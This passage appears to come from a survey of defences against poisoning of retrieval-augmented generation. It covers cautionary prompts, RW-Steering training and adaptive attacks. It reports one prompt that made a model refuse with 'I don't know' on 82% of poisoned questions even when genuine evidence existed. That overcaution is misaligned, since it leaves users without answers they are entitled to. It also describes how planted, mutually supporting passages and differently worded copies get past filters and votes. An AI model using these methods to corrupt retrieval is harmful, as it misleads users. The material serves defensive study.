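The easiest defence is to tell the model to be careful with the passages it is given. Yu and colleagues tested two versions with a DeepSeek model on SciFact and Natural Questions, where ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer 34% of the time on average. In the first, they told the model to look for contradictions between passages, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know", which lowered the rate to 24%. In the second, they asked the model to classify the whole set of passages as safe or dangerous, then answer from the passages if they were safe and from its own knowledge if not. This lowered the rate to 10% but took twice as many calls to the model.

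The first prompt made the model so cautious that it replied "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions, even when genuine evidence was available. (That figure and the 24% add up to more than 100%, so either some answers counted as both or the two rates cover different questions.) In other cases, the model noted a contradiction in its reasoning but still endorsed the planted claim. Yu and colleagues call this the *monitoring–control gap*.

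A prompt can improve a model's accuracy when there is no attack but make an attack more likely to succeed. InstructRAG prompts the answering model to explain which passages are useful before it answers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy without an attack from 82% to 86%, but also raised the success rate of PoisonedRAG, an attack, from 48% to 63% with one planted passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to 41%. An operator would therefore have to test such a prompt on the model in use.

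Warning models about particular tendencies has had mixed results. Telling models to ignore repetition helped only partly in *Whose Facts Win?*, and telling AI assistants to reconsider a unanimous answer had no effect in *Unanimously Wrong* without new documents. This suggests that a prompt against conformity works better when the system can consult other documents. Searching for evidence against the first answer would require at least one more round of retrieval.

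The warning about intent in *The Facade of Truth* worked against fabricated evidence. But such a warning might also make a model discount true evidence, so an operator should test it on genuine passages too. Wu and Saxena's instructions to think critically failed against one-sided passages, which is unsurprising, since reading five accurate passages critically won't reveal what they leave out.

Tone-aware reading has even less support as a defence. In the tests by Reichman and colleagues, neutral rewriting helped with true passages but hardly at all when some were false and sarcastic. Rewriting may be worth an extra model call to improve ordinary accuracy, but it can't remove the false date from an emotional page about the tramway, and it may remove a sarcastic tone that would have warned the reader.

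### Training the reader

A developer can also train a model to discount bad passages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, start from the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn to associate events. They adapt it to describe how much each kind of passage contributes to an answer:

ΔV = c · (1 − V)

V is the current share of the answer that reflects one kind of passage, ΔV is the increase when the reader receives another passage of that kind, and c is a constant. The next passage adds more when V is small. If c is 0.3, the first false passage adds 0.30, the second 0.21 and the third about 0.15.

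A filter that removed four of five false passages (80%) would reduce their combined influence by only 64%, from a share of about 0.83 to 0.30. In one test, adding a single fake news item to twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted few false claims after one report but most after three copies, so the later copies added more than the first. A partial filter would therefore hurt an attacker more when the target is a model like phi4.

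Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to label bad passages and then, separately, to answer questions often recognises a harmful passage but fails to keep it out of the answer. Yu and colleagues observed a similar gap with prompts. Wang and colleagues' method, RW-Steering, trains the model to produce the labels and the answer as one piece of text. A second stage adds examples with up to three bad passages in varying positions among good ones, so that the model learns to cope with the few it fails to label.

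In the reported results, the best model's quality score rose by 39.8% on average across different mixtures of good and bad passages. The score rewards similarity to a reference answer and the absence of inappropriate content. The bad passages included hate speech and private data as well as fake news and false facts, so the figure doesn't measure a drop in attack success rate. The training also requires labelled examples and a model that the operator can retrain, which makes it a larger commitment than a prompt.

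### Attackers who know the defence

Xiang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned security claims in machine learning. Their guarantee for RobustRAG avoids this problem because it holds even against an attacker who knows the model, the corpus, the question and every detail of the defence. But it covers only a limited number of poisoned passages, and fails when five of the ten passages are poisoned.

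Other defences have been tested only against particular attacks. Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted passages to make them harder to cluster. With Mistral-Nemo-12B on Natural Questions, the attack success rate against TrustRAG stayed between 1% and 9%. This is encouraging, but the test used both of TrustRAG's stages, so the model's own knowledge may have helped it reject passages that clustering missed. An attacker could remove much of that protection by choosing questions the model couldn't answer without retrieved text.

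Yu and colleagues designed three attacks against their own system. Plausible claims in the expected form got through all its checks 16.7% of the time, contradictory evidence meant to confuse the Gate got through 32.7% of the time, and planted documents that supported one another got through 63.3% of the time. The last attack is the most serious because an attacker needs no special access to write several pages that agree.

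Qian adapted the SilentRetrieval attack to a known re-ranker. The attack's success rate rose from 46.8% to 51.2% against the re-ranker alone, and from 41.5% to 44.1% against the hybrid retriever and re-ranker together. Preparing each passage took roughly three times as long. The re-ranker was small, and the attacker could copy it exactly. Qian did not adapt the attack to larger re-rankers or to the vote. The obvious way to attack a vote is to plant more passages, worded differently enough that a similarity filter keeps them.
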